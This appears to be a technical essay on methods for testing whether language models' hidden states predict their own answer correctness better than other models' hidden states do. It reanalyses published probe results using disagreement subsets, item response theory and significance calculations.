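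Gemma's hidden states predict its own correctness better than other models' hidden states do, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because they also predict other models' correctness so well. Ashuach and colleagues report that Gemma was the best external source in 7 of 9 factual cases with linear probes and in all 9 with MLPs. Gemma is itself the target in three of those nine cases (three targets on three datasets), so it can be an external source in only six, and the counts presumably include the cases where it predicts itself. Even so, its hidden states are unusually informative about whether models of this size will answer correctly.

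Ashuach and colleagues consider two explanations. Gemma may represent the difficulty of questions better than the other models do. Alternatively, each model may have a private signal about its own success, and Gemma's signal may be a good substitute for the target model's because the models agree on about 80% of factual questions. Results on the full test sets cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they turn to the questions on which the models disagree.

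Differences in source strength can be much larger than anything in the table above. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, used the hidden states of six open models to predict the correctness of eleven others, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They were building a router, a system that sends each question to a suitable model. Here are the AUROCs for three of the targets:

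| Source | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.901 | 0.837 | 0.786 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 0.899 | 0.827 | 0.775 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.865 | 0.804 | 0.748 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.859 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.735 |

The six sources rank in this order for all eleven targets. The gap between the best and the worst is 5 to 7 points for every target, while Gemma's lead on itself was about 2 points. None of these sources is also a target in this grid, so self-knowledge cannot explain the ranking. Size explains only part of it, since Qwen3.5-35B beats two models with about 120 billion parameters.

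Varshney and colleagues also report several cases in which another model's hidden states predicted a target model's correctness better than the target's own did. We would expect this whenever the other model is much stronger, and it does not rule out a small advantage from using the target's own hidden states.

The stable ranking makes it more plausible that a source is roughly equally strong for every target. If that also holds for the models of Ashuach and colleagues, their full-set results are consistent with a small bonus for self-probes. On the three factual datasets, Gemma's self-probe leads by 0.019 on average. If this lead came entirely from Gemma being a better source, every other target's self-probe should trail Gemma's probe on that target by at least 0.019. But the other three self-probes trail their best rival by only 0.003 to 0.010 on average.

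A bonus of about 0.008 for every model would fit these numbers better. For example, if Gemma were the stronger source by 0.011, it would lead Llama by 0.019 on Gemma's answers and by 0.003 on Llama's, which matches the average differences in the table. This is only a rough inference from rounded figures, and it assumes that Llama and Gemma are each other's closest rivals. It shows that a bonus shared by every model can be visible only in the strongest source when each self-probe is compared with its best rival. Publishing the AUROC of every cell would let readers estimate the bonus directly.

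### Fine-tuned predictors and the MMLU result

Xiao and colleagues conclude more firmly that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned language models on a target model's graded answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In the "answerless" version, the fine-tuned model receives the question and the target's name and predicts, with a "yes" or "no", whether the target will answer correctly. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

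The researchers prefer to hide the answers when comparing models of different ability, because a predictor given the answer can also check it. When the answers were included, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama predicting its own. Qwen is better on MMLU, so it can detect more of Llama's mistakes.

Without the answers, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues present this similarity as one of their main pieces of evidence against self-knowledge. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would be about 78.3% accurate, slightly better than both. Likewise, Qwen2.5-72B answers 83.5% correctly, and the two models predict its correctness with 83.1% and 82.8% accuracy. Equal accuracy at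 this level is no evidence for or against self-knowledge, because a predictor could achieve it without distinguishing between any two questions.

The AUROCs in the appendix are more useful, since they show that the predictors did learn something:

| Predictor built from | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

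Qwen leads by 0.031 on its own answers, and Llama trails by 0.006 on its own. The average own-model advantage is about 0.013, the same as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. The appendix has two more answerless grids that allow the same calculation. The last column of the table below gives the stronger source's lead, averaged over both targets.

| Pair of models | First model's lead on itself | Second model's lead on itself | Average | Stronger source, and its lead |
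|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.013 | B, 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 | Qwen2.5-72B, 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 | Llama3.1-8B, 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 | Qwen3-8B, 0.037 |

In every pair, the stronger source predicts its own correctness clearly better than the other source does, and the weaker source has no such advantage. Testing only Qwen3-8B would therefore show a self-advantage of 0.042, while testing only Qwen2.5-7B would show another model predicting its correctness better than it does itself. Both results come mostly from the difference in strength between the sources.

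The averages are all positive but too small to rely on. Two of the grids include Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself on the answerless task, with an AUROC of 0.719 in one and 0.730 in the other. Since two versions of the same measurement can differ by 0.011, an average advantage of 0.005 or even 0.013 could easily be noise. MMLU's format also makes any real signal harder to find, because a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and no predictor can predict which guesses will be right. Xiao and colleagues are therefore right that there is no large advantage, but their data do not rule out one of about 0.01.

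Records of other models' correctness improved prediction more than access to the target model did. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B, which they called a Generalized Correctness Model, on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct, without seeing them, with an AUROC of 0.781. The same base model trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record reached 0.735, and Llama3.1-8B trained on its own record reached 0.728. Part of the improvement may come from having eight times as many labels, but the other models' labels could help only because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

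Another limit of these experiments is that fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes how the source processes the question, so the predictor no longer reads the state from which the target would have answered. Fine-tuning may also give an external model features that its frozen hidden states lacked, which could hide a real advantage of the self-probe. The same caution applies to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which found no self-advantage when fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour rather than their correctness. The predictors of Ashuach and colleagues and of Varshney and colleagues avoid this problem because they read the hidden states of unchanged models.

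### Choosing the models

The models in the square grid should be similar in size and accuracy, because averaging removes differences in source strength only if a strong source is equally strong for every target. When one source leads by 0.037 and the expected bonus is around 0.01, a modest departure from that assumption could create a false bonus or hide a real one. The pair of models used by Kadavath and colleagues is a good example of close matching.

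The two models' training data should differ, though. Two models that learned from the same text will know many of the same facts and fail on many of the same questions, so either one's hidden states will predict which questions both answer correctly. A tie between them would then be only weak evidence that the probes read difficulty rather than knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B come from the same developer and have the smallest average advantage of the four pairs, which fits this concern, although the difference is well within the noise.

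At least one additional source model should be clearly stronger than the targets. If the self-probe predicts better than a probe on that source, its advantage is much less likely to come from a better representation of the question. If it predicts worse, the result is inconclusive, because the stronger source's advantage may outweigh a real benefit from reading the target's own hidden states. A source's strength should be judged by how well it predicts the correctness of other models, since parameter count is an unreliable guide. All the hidden states should also be compressed to the same number of components, as Varshney and colleagues did with 100, so that a source doesn't do better just because its hidden states have more dimensions.

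The number of questions matters as much as the choice of models. If a model answers half the questions correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015 with 1,000 questions and about 0.005 with 10,000. The difference between two probes can be estimated somewhat more precisely because both are tested on the same questions. Even so, GSM1K, with about 1,000 questions, is too small to detect a bonus of 0.01, while HotpotQA and MATH, with about 10,000 each, might be just large enough.

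## Testing on questions where models disagree

If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, a probe on either one will predict the other's correctness fairly well, whether it reads the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They suspected this agreement was why self-probes had no general advantage on the full test sets, so they compared the same probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly.

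### How agreement hides a model-specific signal

In an invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model's hidden states encode whether a question is easy or hard, and also contain a weak sign that the model itself will answer correctly. This sign appears on 60% of the questions the model will get right and 40% of those it will get wrong.

| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Only the target right | Only the other model right |
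|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 350 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 hard | 50 | 350 | 50 | 50 |

The self-probe learns to rank easy questions above hard ones and, among equally hard questions, to rank those with the target's sign higher. The external probe does the same with the other model's sign, which is useful because the two models usually get the same questions right.

The target gets 500 questions right and 500 wrong, which makes 250,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 160,000 pairs, the correct answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so both probes get full credit. In 10,000 pairs the reverse is true, and both get no credit. In the remaining 80,000 pairs the two questions are equally difficult, and the self-probe averages 0.6 per pair while the external probe averages 0.5375. The AUROCs are 0.832 and 0.812, a difference of only 0.02.

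On the 200 disagreements, the self-probe scores 0.55 and the external probe 0.45, a difference of 0.10. The hidden states and the probes are the same as in the test on the full set, where the difference was only 0.02. It was smaller there because the other model's sign was a good substitute for the target's on four questions out of five. Another model that represents difficulty slightly better could easily have eliminated it.

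### Running the test

1. Grade both models on every question.
2. Train the self-probe and the external probe on the target's labels, using the whole training set.
3. Score the held-out questions with both probes.
4. Discard the held-out questions on which the two models' labels match, and compute both AUROCs on the rest.

Each pair of models has its own subset. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it contains 1,588 of about 10,000 questions.

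The experimenter should not retrain the probes on only the questions where the models disagree. On those questions, the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so an external probe could learn to detect the other model's failures and use those to predict the target's successes. In the example, retraining would bring both probes to 0.60 and erase the difference between them, even though each model still has a signal of its own. Ashuach and colleagues give this inversion as their reason for training on all the questions and filtering only at the end.

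A simple model of difficulty shows why the subset can remove it. Suppose that a question of difficulty d gives the target odds of a/d of being right and the other model odds of b/d, where a and b are the two models' abilities. If the two outcomes are independent once the difficulty is fixed, then

P(only the target is right) / P(only the other is right) = (a/d) / (b/d) = a/b

Among the questions where the two models disagree, those that only the target answers correctly are, on the whole, no easier than those that only the other model answers correctly. So a probe that detects only difficulty scores 0.5 on these questions.

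The cancellation fails if difficulty affects the two models unequally. Suppose the other model does very well on easy questions and very badly on hard ones, while the target's accuracy declines slowly with difficulty. The questions that only the target answers correctly will then be mostly hard, and a probe that reads difficulty will score below 0.5.

Within this subset, the target also does better on some topics than others, and any probe trained on the target's labels, including an external one, can learn which topics those are. A score above 0.5 on disagreements therefore doesn't by itself show that the hidden states carry a model-specific signal, so the probes still need to be compared.

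### The first cross-experiment

Kadavath and colleagues looked at disagreements between their two models, A and B, in 2022, before they ran the two-by-two experiment with swapped labels. They trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B answered correctly. The table gives the average predicted chance of knowing the answer.

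| Predictor | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right | Difference in favour of own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.463 | 0.408 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.068 |

The two differences average about 0.06 and are probably not noise. If we assume that individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25, each difference has a standard error of about 0.013, so both are more than four standard errors above zero. If the predictions are also normally distributed, the differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.57.

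A's predictor also scores the questions that only A gets right higher than those that only B gets right, and B's predictor does the reverse. A single ranking from easy to hard could not produce both orders, so shared difficulty cannot fully explain the scores.

The labels could explain the 0.06 difference, however. Each predictor was trained on its own model's record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned that model's strong topics. Take the earlier pair of models with opposite profiles, each right on 80% of one topic and 30% of the other. Suppose their successes are independent within each topic, and a predictor knows only the topic and the first model's success rates. Its predictions will average 0.75 on questions that only the first model gets right and 0.35 on questions that only the second gets right, a difference of 0.40 without using any hidden states. A and B had different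 training data, so their strong topics may differ too, and a much milder contrast than in this example could produce a difference of 0.06.

The swapped-label experiment controls for this, because the predictors built from A and from B are trained on the same labels. On the full set of questions, only B had an advantage in predicting itself. Kadavath and colleagues repeated the experiment on only the questions where the models differed and report "similar results". The small differences in the table above favour both models, but the result is mixed when the labels are the same.

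### Factual questions and mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues keep the labels equal throughout. In their main analysis, the self-probe beat the best external probe on disagreements in all nine factual settings (three targets on three datasets), and each difference was significant by their test. The result was the same in all nine settings when they used small neural networks instead of logistic regression. In mathematics, the self-probes had no advantage.

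The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%. This seems to be the share of the remaining gap that the self-probe closes, since the differences in AUROC are smaller. The two figures together also reveal the AUROCs themselves. Rearranging the formula for the gap closed gives

AUROC of the external probe = 1 − (difference in AUROC / gap closed)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 and a gap closed of 6.8% imply that the external probe scores 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The table shows the same calculation for the extended experiment, which adds the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and a source. The scores are averages over layers. The recovered values are in brackets, with the external probe first and the self-probe second. They may be off by about 0.02 because the published figures are rounded.

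| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 (0.55 to 0.57) | +0.034 (0.50 to 0.53) | +0.025 (0.48 to 0.50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 (0.50 to 0.53) | +0.018 (0.49 to 0.50) | +0.020 (0.52 to 0.54) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 (0.50 to 0.52) | +0.015 (0.56 to 0.57) | +0.015 (0.56 to 0.57) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 (0.46 to 0.49) | +0.015 (0.53 to 0.55) |

These probes are very weak predictors. For the three smaller models, the self-probes average 0.54 and the best external probes 0.52. Given one question that only the target gets right and one that only the other model gets right, the self-probe picks the one the target gets right 54 times in 100, while chance would give 50. It would be little help in a warning system meant to flag questions that the target gets wrong and another model gets right.

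Averaging over layers understates the signal, because the average includes early layers where the signal is absent. At the best layers, the nine differences for the smaller models average 0.046 instead of 0.022, with the largest, 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA, and the self-probes score about 0.53 to 0.59. Training on the full set also lowers scores on the disagreements, because the probe gives a large weight to difficulty, which is useless on those questions and scrambles their order. This is why the self-probe in the invented example scores 0.55 on the disagreements, although the sign alone would score 0.60.

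Adding the larger model, Qwen-3-32B, weakened some results. Against the stronger set of external probes, seven of the original nine layer-averaged differences remain significant. The other two are both on Mintaka, the smallest factual dataset. Qwen-3-32B has no advantage on Mintaka. The paper's text describes Qwen-3-32B's advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA as significant for both layer averages and best layers, but the table marks the best-layer result on TriviaQA, +0.012, as not significant. One larger model is not enough to tell whether the signal fades with model size.

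The self-probe's advantage on factual questions grows with depth. It is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers and becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with retrieval from memory, which other research places in the middle layers. The pattern also counts against the idea that the self-probe does better because of the question's surface features, since early layers already represent those.

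On MATH, the advantage fluctuates around zero at every depth. The recovered AUROCs are about 0.66 for both probes when Gemma is the target, but about 0.38, well below chance, when Llama is the target. Llama's solo successes were therefore mostly on problems that both probes rated as likely failures. We would expect this if the other model's success fell more steeply with difficulty than Llama's did, in which case the subset had not removed shared difficulty from MATH. The tie still makes a large self-probe advantage unlikely, because the MATH subsets for the smaller models have between 2,519 and 2,967 questions. It is weaker support for the paper's suggestion that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem rather than the particular model.

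On GSM1K, the external probes beat the three smaller models' self-probes by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers. Those three models disagree with one another on only 142 to 216 questions, so these margins are very uncertain.

### When the other model creates the gap

Inverted labels can also distort the test itself, though Ashuach and colleagues discuss this problem only for training. Suppose an external probe has learned to predict the target's success from signs that the source model will succeed. In the disagreement subset, the source succeeds exactly where the target fails, so those signs now indicate that the target will fail. The external probe can then score below 0.5 and leave the self-probe ahead, even if the target's hidden states encode only the question's difficulty.

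The invented example makes this easy to check. Keep the 1,000 questions and the 60/40 signs, and vary which model has one:

| Which model has a sign of its own success | Full set: self-probe, external probe | Difference | Disagreements: self-probe, external probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.800, 0.800 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Both | 0.832, 0.812 | +0.020 | 0.55, 0.45 | +0.10 |
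| Only the target | 0.832, 0.800 | +0.032 | 0.55, 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Only the other model | 0.800, 0.812 | −0.012 | 0.50, 0.45 | +0.05 |

When only the other model has a sign, the self-probe trails slightly on the full set and leads by 0.05 on the disagreements. A researcher who saw only the result on the disagreements would credit the target with knowledge it doesn't have. Llama's published results on HotpotQA look fairly similar. Its self-probe trails by 0.012 on the full set and leads by 0.020 on the disagreements.

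Lu observed a similar reversal with a model's verdict on its own answer, which usually matches whether the answer is actually correct. In test cases where the verdict and actual correctness imply opposite rankings, the direction associated with correctness scored below chance in every transfer between mathematical reasoning and factual recall, for all four models. A probe that scores well when two labels agree may therefore be tracking the wrong label, which becomes visible only in cases where they differ.

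Even so, a gap on the disagreements suggests that at least one model in the pair has a model-specific signal, though it doesn't show which. If neither model's hidden states tracked its own success, and both represented the questions equally well, the probes would tie. In the example, the gap when both models have a sign is the sum of the gaps when only one does. If the two models' signals are about equally strong, each accounts for roughly half of the gap.

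Ashuach and colleagues tested three models and report that self-probes beat external probes on every factual dataset for every pair. If two of the models had no signal of their own, the two kinds of probe would have tied for that pair, so at least two models probably have one. A difference in how well the models represent questions would not explain the pattern either, because probes on the model with better representations should then win whether they predict that model's correctness or the other's.

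The recovered AUROCs do not show how much of each gap comes from the target model. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the self-probe is at 0.50 and the external probe is slightly below, as we would expect if the source model's signal caused the gap. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the same two datasets, both probes are well above 0.50, perhaps because they can learn a clear profile of its strong and weak topics from its labels. Unequal effects of difficulty could also push the scores either way. The gap's growth with depth does not identify its source, because a signal in the source model would probably also grow with depth and push the external probe's score further down.

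An embedding model would make a cleaner comparison. It doesn't answer questions, so its representation has no success of its own to track. The experimenter would choose the disagreements between the target and another language model as before, then score three probes on them, all trained on the target's labels. The gap splits into two parts:

self-probe − other model's probe = (self-probe − embedding probe) + (embedding probe − other model's probe)

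If the embedding represents the question as well as the two language models do, the first bracket is the target's signal and the second is the damage from the other model's inverted signal. In the last row of the table, the first bracket would be zero and the second would be 0.05. Ashuach and colleagues already train probes on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so this comparison would need little extra work.

If the encoder doesn't represent clues that any language model would represent, though, the first bracket will be too large. A third language model can serve as a check. When Gemma and Llama disagree, for example, Qwen is sometimes right along with Gemma and sometimes along with Llama, so its own signal is not systematically reversed. If Gemma's self-probe outperforms both the embedding probe and the Qwen probe on these questions, inversion is no longer a good explanation.

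### The reply about distribution shift

Ashuach and colleagues also consider the objection that questions where models disagree are unusual. These questions are often near the limit of what the models know, and their hidden states might differ from those on ordinary questions in a way that happens to favour self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a general shift should hurt both probes equally, whereas the external probes "degrade substantially" and the self-probes keep an advantage.

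The recovered scores weaken this reply. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe falls from about 0.75 on the full set to 0.53 on the disagreements, and the external probe falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Across the nine settings, both kinds of probe fall by roughly 0.2, and the external probes lose between 0.004 and 0.032 more than the self-probes. For Gemma, much of the self-probe's advantage on the disagreements was already there on the full set.

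There is also no strong reason to expect a shift to hurt both probes equally, since probes that read different networks can fail at different rates on unusual questions. An inverted signal would produce the slightly larger fall seen in the external probes, so that fall can't help rule out an inverted signal.

### How many disagreements are enough

Restricting the test to disagreements discards about four-fifths of the factual questions. When a probe is close to guessing, the standard error of its AUROC is approximately

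SE ≈ √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

where n₁ is the number of questions that only the target gets right and n₂ the number that only the other model gets right. With an equal split, this is about 1/√(3n) for n disagreements.

| Subset | Disagreements | Standard error with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B | 2,967 | 0.011 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma and Llama | 1,588 | 0.014 |
| Mintaka, Gemma and Llama | 805 | 0.020 |
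| GSM1K, Gemma and Llama | 186 | 0.042 |
| GSM1K, Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B | 142 | 0.049 |

An uneven split increases the standard error. If one model accounted for 80% of the 1,588 solo successes, it would rise from 0.014 to 0.018. This is another reason to pair models of similar accuracy.

Comparing two probes requires the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs, which depends on how similarly the probes rank the questions. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has the same standard error as a single AUROC. A gap of 0.034 on 1,588 questions is then about 2.4 standard errors, and a gap of 0.015 is about one. Detecting a true gap of 0.02 four times out of five would take about 6,500 questions where the models disagree, or about 33,000 questions in total if they agree on 80% of them. The published factual datasets have between 4,000 and 10,000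 questions.

All nine results are positive, which is more convincing than any single result, but the nine experiments are not independent. The TriviaQA questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree are used twice, once with each model as the target, with the labels swapped. In the invented example, the gap is the same with either model as the target, whichever model has the sign. An unlucky sample of questions could therefore produce two misleading gaps.

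The significance test adds to the problem. Ashuach and colleagues apply a paired t-test to the ten cross-validation folds, although any two of the training sets have eight-ninths of their questions in common. A standard correction for this overlap adds the ratio of test to training data to the variance term:

1/10 becomes 1/10 + 1/9

This correction reduces the t statistic by a factor of about 1.45, so a result needs an uncorrected value of about 3.3 to pass the usual 5% threshold of 2.26. The paper's adjustment for the number of comparisons does not fix this problem. The folds are also small, with about 160 of the Gemma–Llama disagreements on TriviaQA in each and fewer than 20 of those on GSM1K.

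The paper also computes intervals for individual AUROCs by resampling the held-out predictions 1,000 times. Using the same method for the difference between the two probes would avoid relying on the ten small folds. Each resample should draw whole questions, keeping every model's labels and scores together, to account for the links between targets. Repeating the training with several random splits would show how much the difference depends on the particular probes trained.

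### Grading errors look like disagreements

Suppose that two models truly disagree on 1,750 of 10,000 questions, and that the grader mislabels 2% of each model's answers at random. Of the 8,250 questions on which the models agree, about 323 will have exactly one wrong label and enter the disagreement subset by mistake. The subset will then contain about 2,000 questions, 16% of them spurious. The target's label will be wrong on about 8% of the subset, compared with 2% of the full set.

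Random errors in the correctness labels mostly add noise and shrink the gap, but systematic errors can create one. Ashuach and colleagues count a factual answer as correct if any accepted form of it appears anywhere in the model's output, which is limited to 32 tokens. A model that names several candidates may pass where a more concise model fails, and a model that starts with a long preamble may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. If the target tends to ramble on certain kinds of question, its hidden states may well reflect this better than another model's do. The self-probe would then have an advantage in predicting the labels, but that advantage would come from the target's answering style rather than its knowledge.

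The disagreements are few enough to check by hand. Someone who regrades 200 of them, without knowing which model wrote which answer, can estimate how many come from grading errors and whether most of those errors affect one model's answers. If grading errors cause a large share of the disagreements, the experimenter should correct the labels on the whole subset and recompute the gap. The probes were also trained on the flawed labels, so if the errors are systematic, the experimenter should regrade the training questions and refit the probes.

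## Removing shared difficulty with many models or human ratings

With graded answers from dozens of models, or from many people, an experimenter can estimate how hard each question is, work out how often the target model should get it right, and test whether the probe predicts where the target does better or worse than expected. With only two models, the experimenter can't tell which model's quirks produced the gap between the probes.

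### Item response theory

Exam designers use a method called item response theory for this. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and estimates them all from a table of right and wrong answers:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. The Rasch model sets a = 1 for every question, which makes the odds of success e^θ / e^b. Difficulty canceled out on the disagreement subset because the odds there had the same form.

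The part of the target's result that difficulty doesn't explain is the residual:

residual = actual result − P(correct)

### A three-question example

Suppose the target has ability 0, every question has a = 1, and the target answers each question ten times. Probe 1 reads only difficulty, while probe 2 also reads something specific to the target.

| Question | Difficulty b | Expected success | Actual success | Residual | Probe 1 | Probe 2 |
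|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hard | +2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both probes rank the questions in the same order, so over the 30 answers they have the same AUROC, 0.86. Their scores also correlate strongly with the actual success rates, at 0.92 and 0.98. But probe 1's scores have exactly zero correlation with the residuals.

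Probe 2's correlation with the residuals is only 0.21, because its scores still mostly reflect difficulty, which is noise in this comparison. Also subtracting the expected success from its scores leaves −0.05, +0.10 and −0.05, which match the pattern of the residuals perfectly. The comparison therefore has to remove difficulty from both the results and the probe's scores.

With real data, the procedure is:

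1. Collect graded answers to the same questions from many other models, or from people, and estimate each question's a and b.
2. Keep those values fixed, estimate the target's ability from its own answers, and compute the residuals.
3. Use regression to remove the expected success from the probe's scores. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does something similar with a probe that reads a model's reasoning, removing difficulty, length and the source of the problem from its log odds.
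4. Test on held-out questions whether the adjusted scores predict the residuals, and do the same for an external probe.

It is also worth training a probe directly on the residuals, since one trained on raw correctness will learn mostly difficulty.

### Which models to include, and how many

The difficulty estimate should leave out the target model. If two of four other models answer a question correctly and the estimate also counts the target, the success rate will be 3/5 when the target is right and 2/5 when it is wrong. The estimate then contains the label, so removing difficulty also removes some of what the probe should predict. With 50 models, the target's answer shifts the rate by only 0.02, so leaving it out matters most for small groups.

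A small group of models also removes only part of the shared difficulty. Suppose every model has a 70% chance on easy questions and a 30% chance on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Among the questions that exactly two of the four other models get right, half are easy and half are hard, but the estimate gives them all the same difficulty. A probe that reads only difficulty will then predict the target's success on these questions with an AUROC of 0.70, and the experimenter may mistake this for a model-specific signal.

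Using more models makes the difficulty estimates more precise. In the Rasch model, the standard error of b is about 2/√m for a question that half of m similar models get right, which is 0.45 with 20 models and 0.24 with 72. Studies of human test-takers often have far more data. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) excluded questions with fewer than 200 student responses, and its standard errors averaged 0.06 on a scale from about −2.9 to 2.0.

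The target should be counted only when an experimenter groups questions by how many models got them right and computes the probe's AUROC within each group, instead of computing residuals. In the same example, among questions that exactly three of the five models (counting the target) get right, easy questions make up 70% of those the target gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. A probe that reads only difficulty therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. In the Rasch model, difficulty cancels exactly for any number of models. With two models, the questions that exactly one gets right are the disagreement subset. The cancellation can fail when questions differ in discrimination or when models are strong in different topics.

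The models should also be as unrelated as possible. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used residuals to test whether 72 language models agree on MMLU more than difficulty would explain. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models showed almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared only as they added models from other developers. In a group of similar models, a question they all get wrong looks hard, even if the cause is a gap in their shared training data.

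If the target is a Qwen model and the difficulty estimates come from other Qwen models, a probe that detects a gap in knowledge shared by these models will get no credit for it. This is correct when looking for a signal unique to the target, but a mistake when testing whether the probe reads knowledge or difficulty, because a shared gap is still a gap in the target's knowledge.

### How much to control for

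Controlling for only part of a question's difficulty leaves the rest in the residual. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, removing prompt length from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. But length is a small part of what makes a programming task hard, so the remaining signal could still be mostly difficulty.

A single ability score also leaves each language model's strong and weak topics in the residual. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared a statistical model that gives each language model one ability score with another that gives it two, one for science and technology subjects and one for everything else. The two-score model predicted 703,696 held-out responses better, with a difference 8.2 standard errors from zero. But the improvement was only about 0.0003 nats (a unit of log-probability)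 per response, so this particular division explains little about individual answers.

Adding more abilities to the difficulty model would remove more of the topic profile, but it can eventually remove knowledge too. Jo and colleagues prove that some set of hidden question properties can explain any pattern of agreement between models. One such property might be whether the answer appears in text that only some models trained on. The target's "ability" on that dimension would then be its knowledge of that text. It is safer to keep the difficulty model simple and score an external probe on the same residuals, because an external probe trained on the target's labels can also learn the topic profile.

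Controls taken from the target model itself, such as the probability it assigns to its answer, are even riskier because they may contain the signal the probe is supposed to detect.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Human ratings avoid the problem of related models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 mathematics competition problems, whose difficulty was estimated from secondary school students' results using item response theory. They trained two linear probes on the same pre-generation activations, one to predict human difficulty and the other to predict the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

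| Model | Human difficulty | Own success rate | Own success rate, from word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When GPT-OSS-20B reasons longer before answering, probes predict its success less accurately but predict human difficulty equally well. The correlation between the success probe's scores and the human ratings also falls, from about 0.65 to 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the activations represent a model-specific difficulty that is distinct from human difficulty.

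They have good evidence that the two differ, because the probe predicted whether the model's majority answer would be right better than the human ratings did. The formula for partial correlation shows why this matters. With p for the probe's score, s for the model's success and h for the human rating of how easy the problem is, the correlation between p and s after removing h is

r(p,s | h) = [r(p,s) − r(p,h) · r(s,h)] / √[(1 − r(p,h)²)(1 − r(s,h)²)]

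If the probe predicts success better than the ratings do, r(p,s) is larger than r(s,h). Since no correlation exceeds 1, r(p,s) is also larger than r(p,h) · r(s,h). The result is therefore positive, which means some of the probe's signal remains after human difficulty is removed.

But the remaining signal may not be specific to one model. Some problems may be easy for language models but hard for students, for example because they need a lot of routine algebra. Models would share this kind of difficulty, and another model's activations might reveal it just as well. The paper does not test this with external probes, and Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for self-probes over external ones on mathematics.

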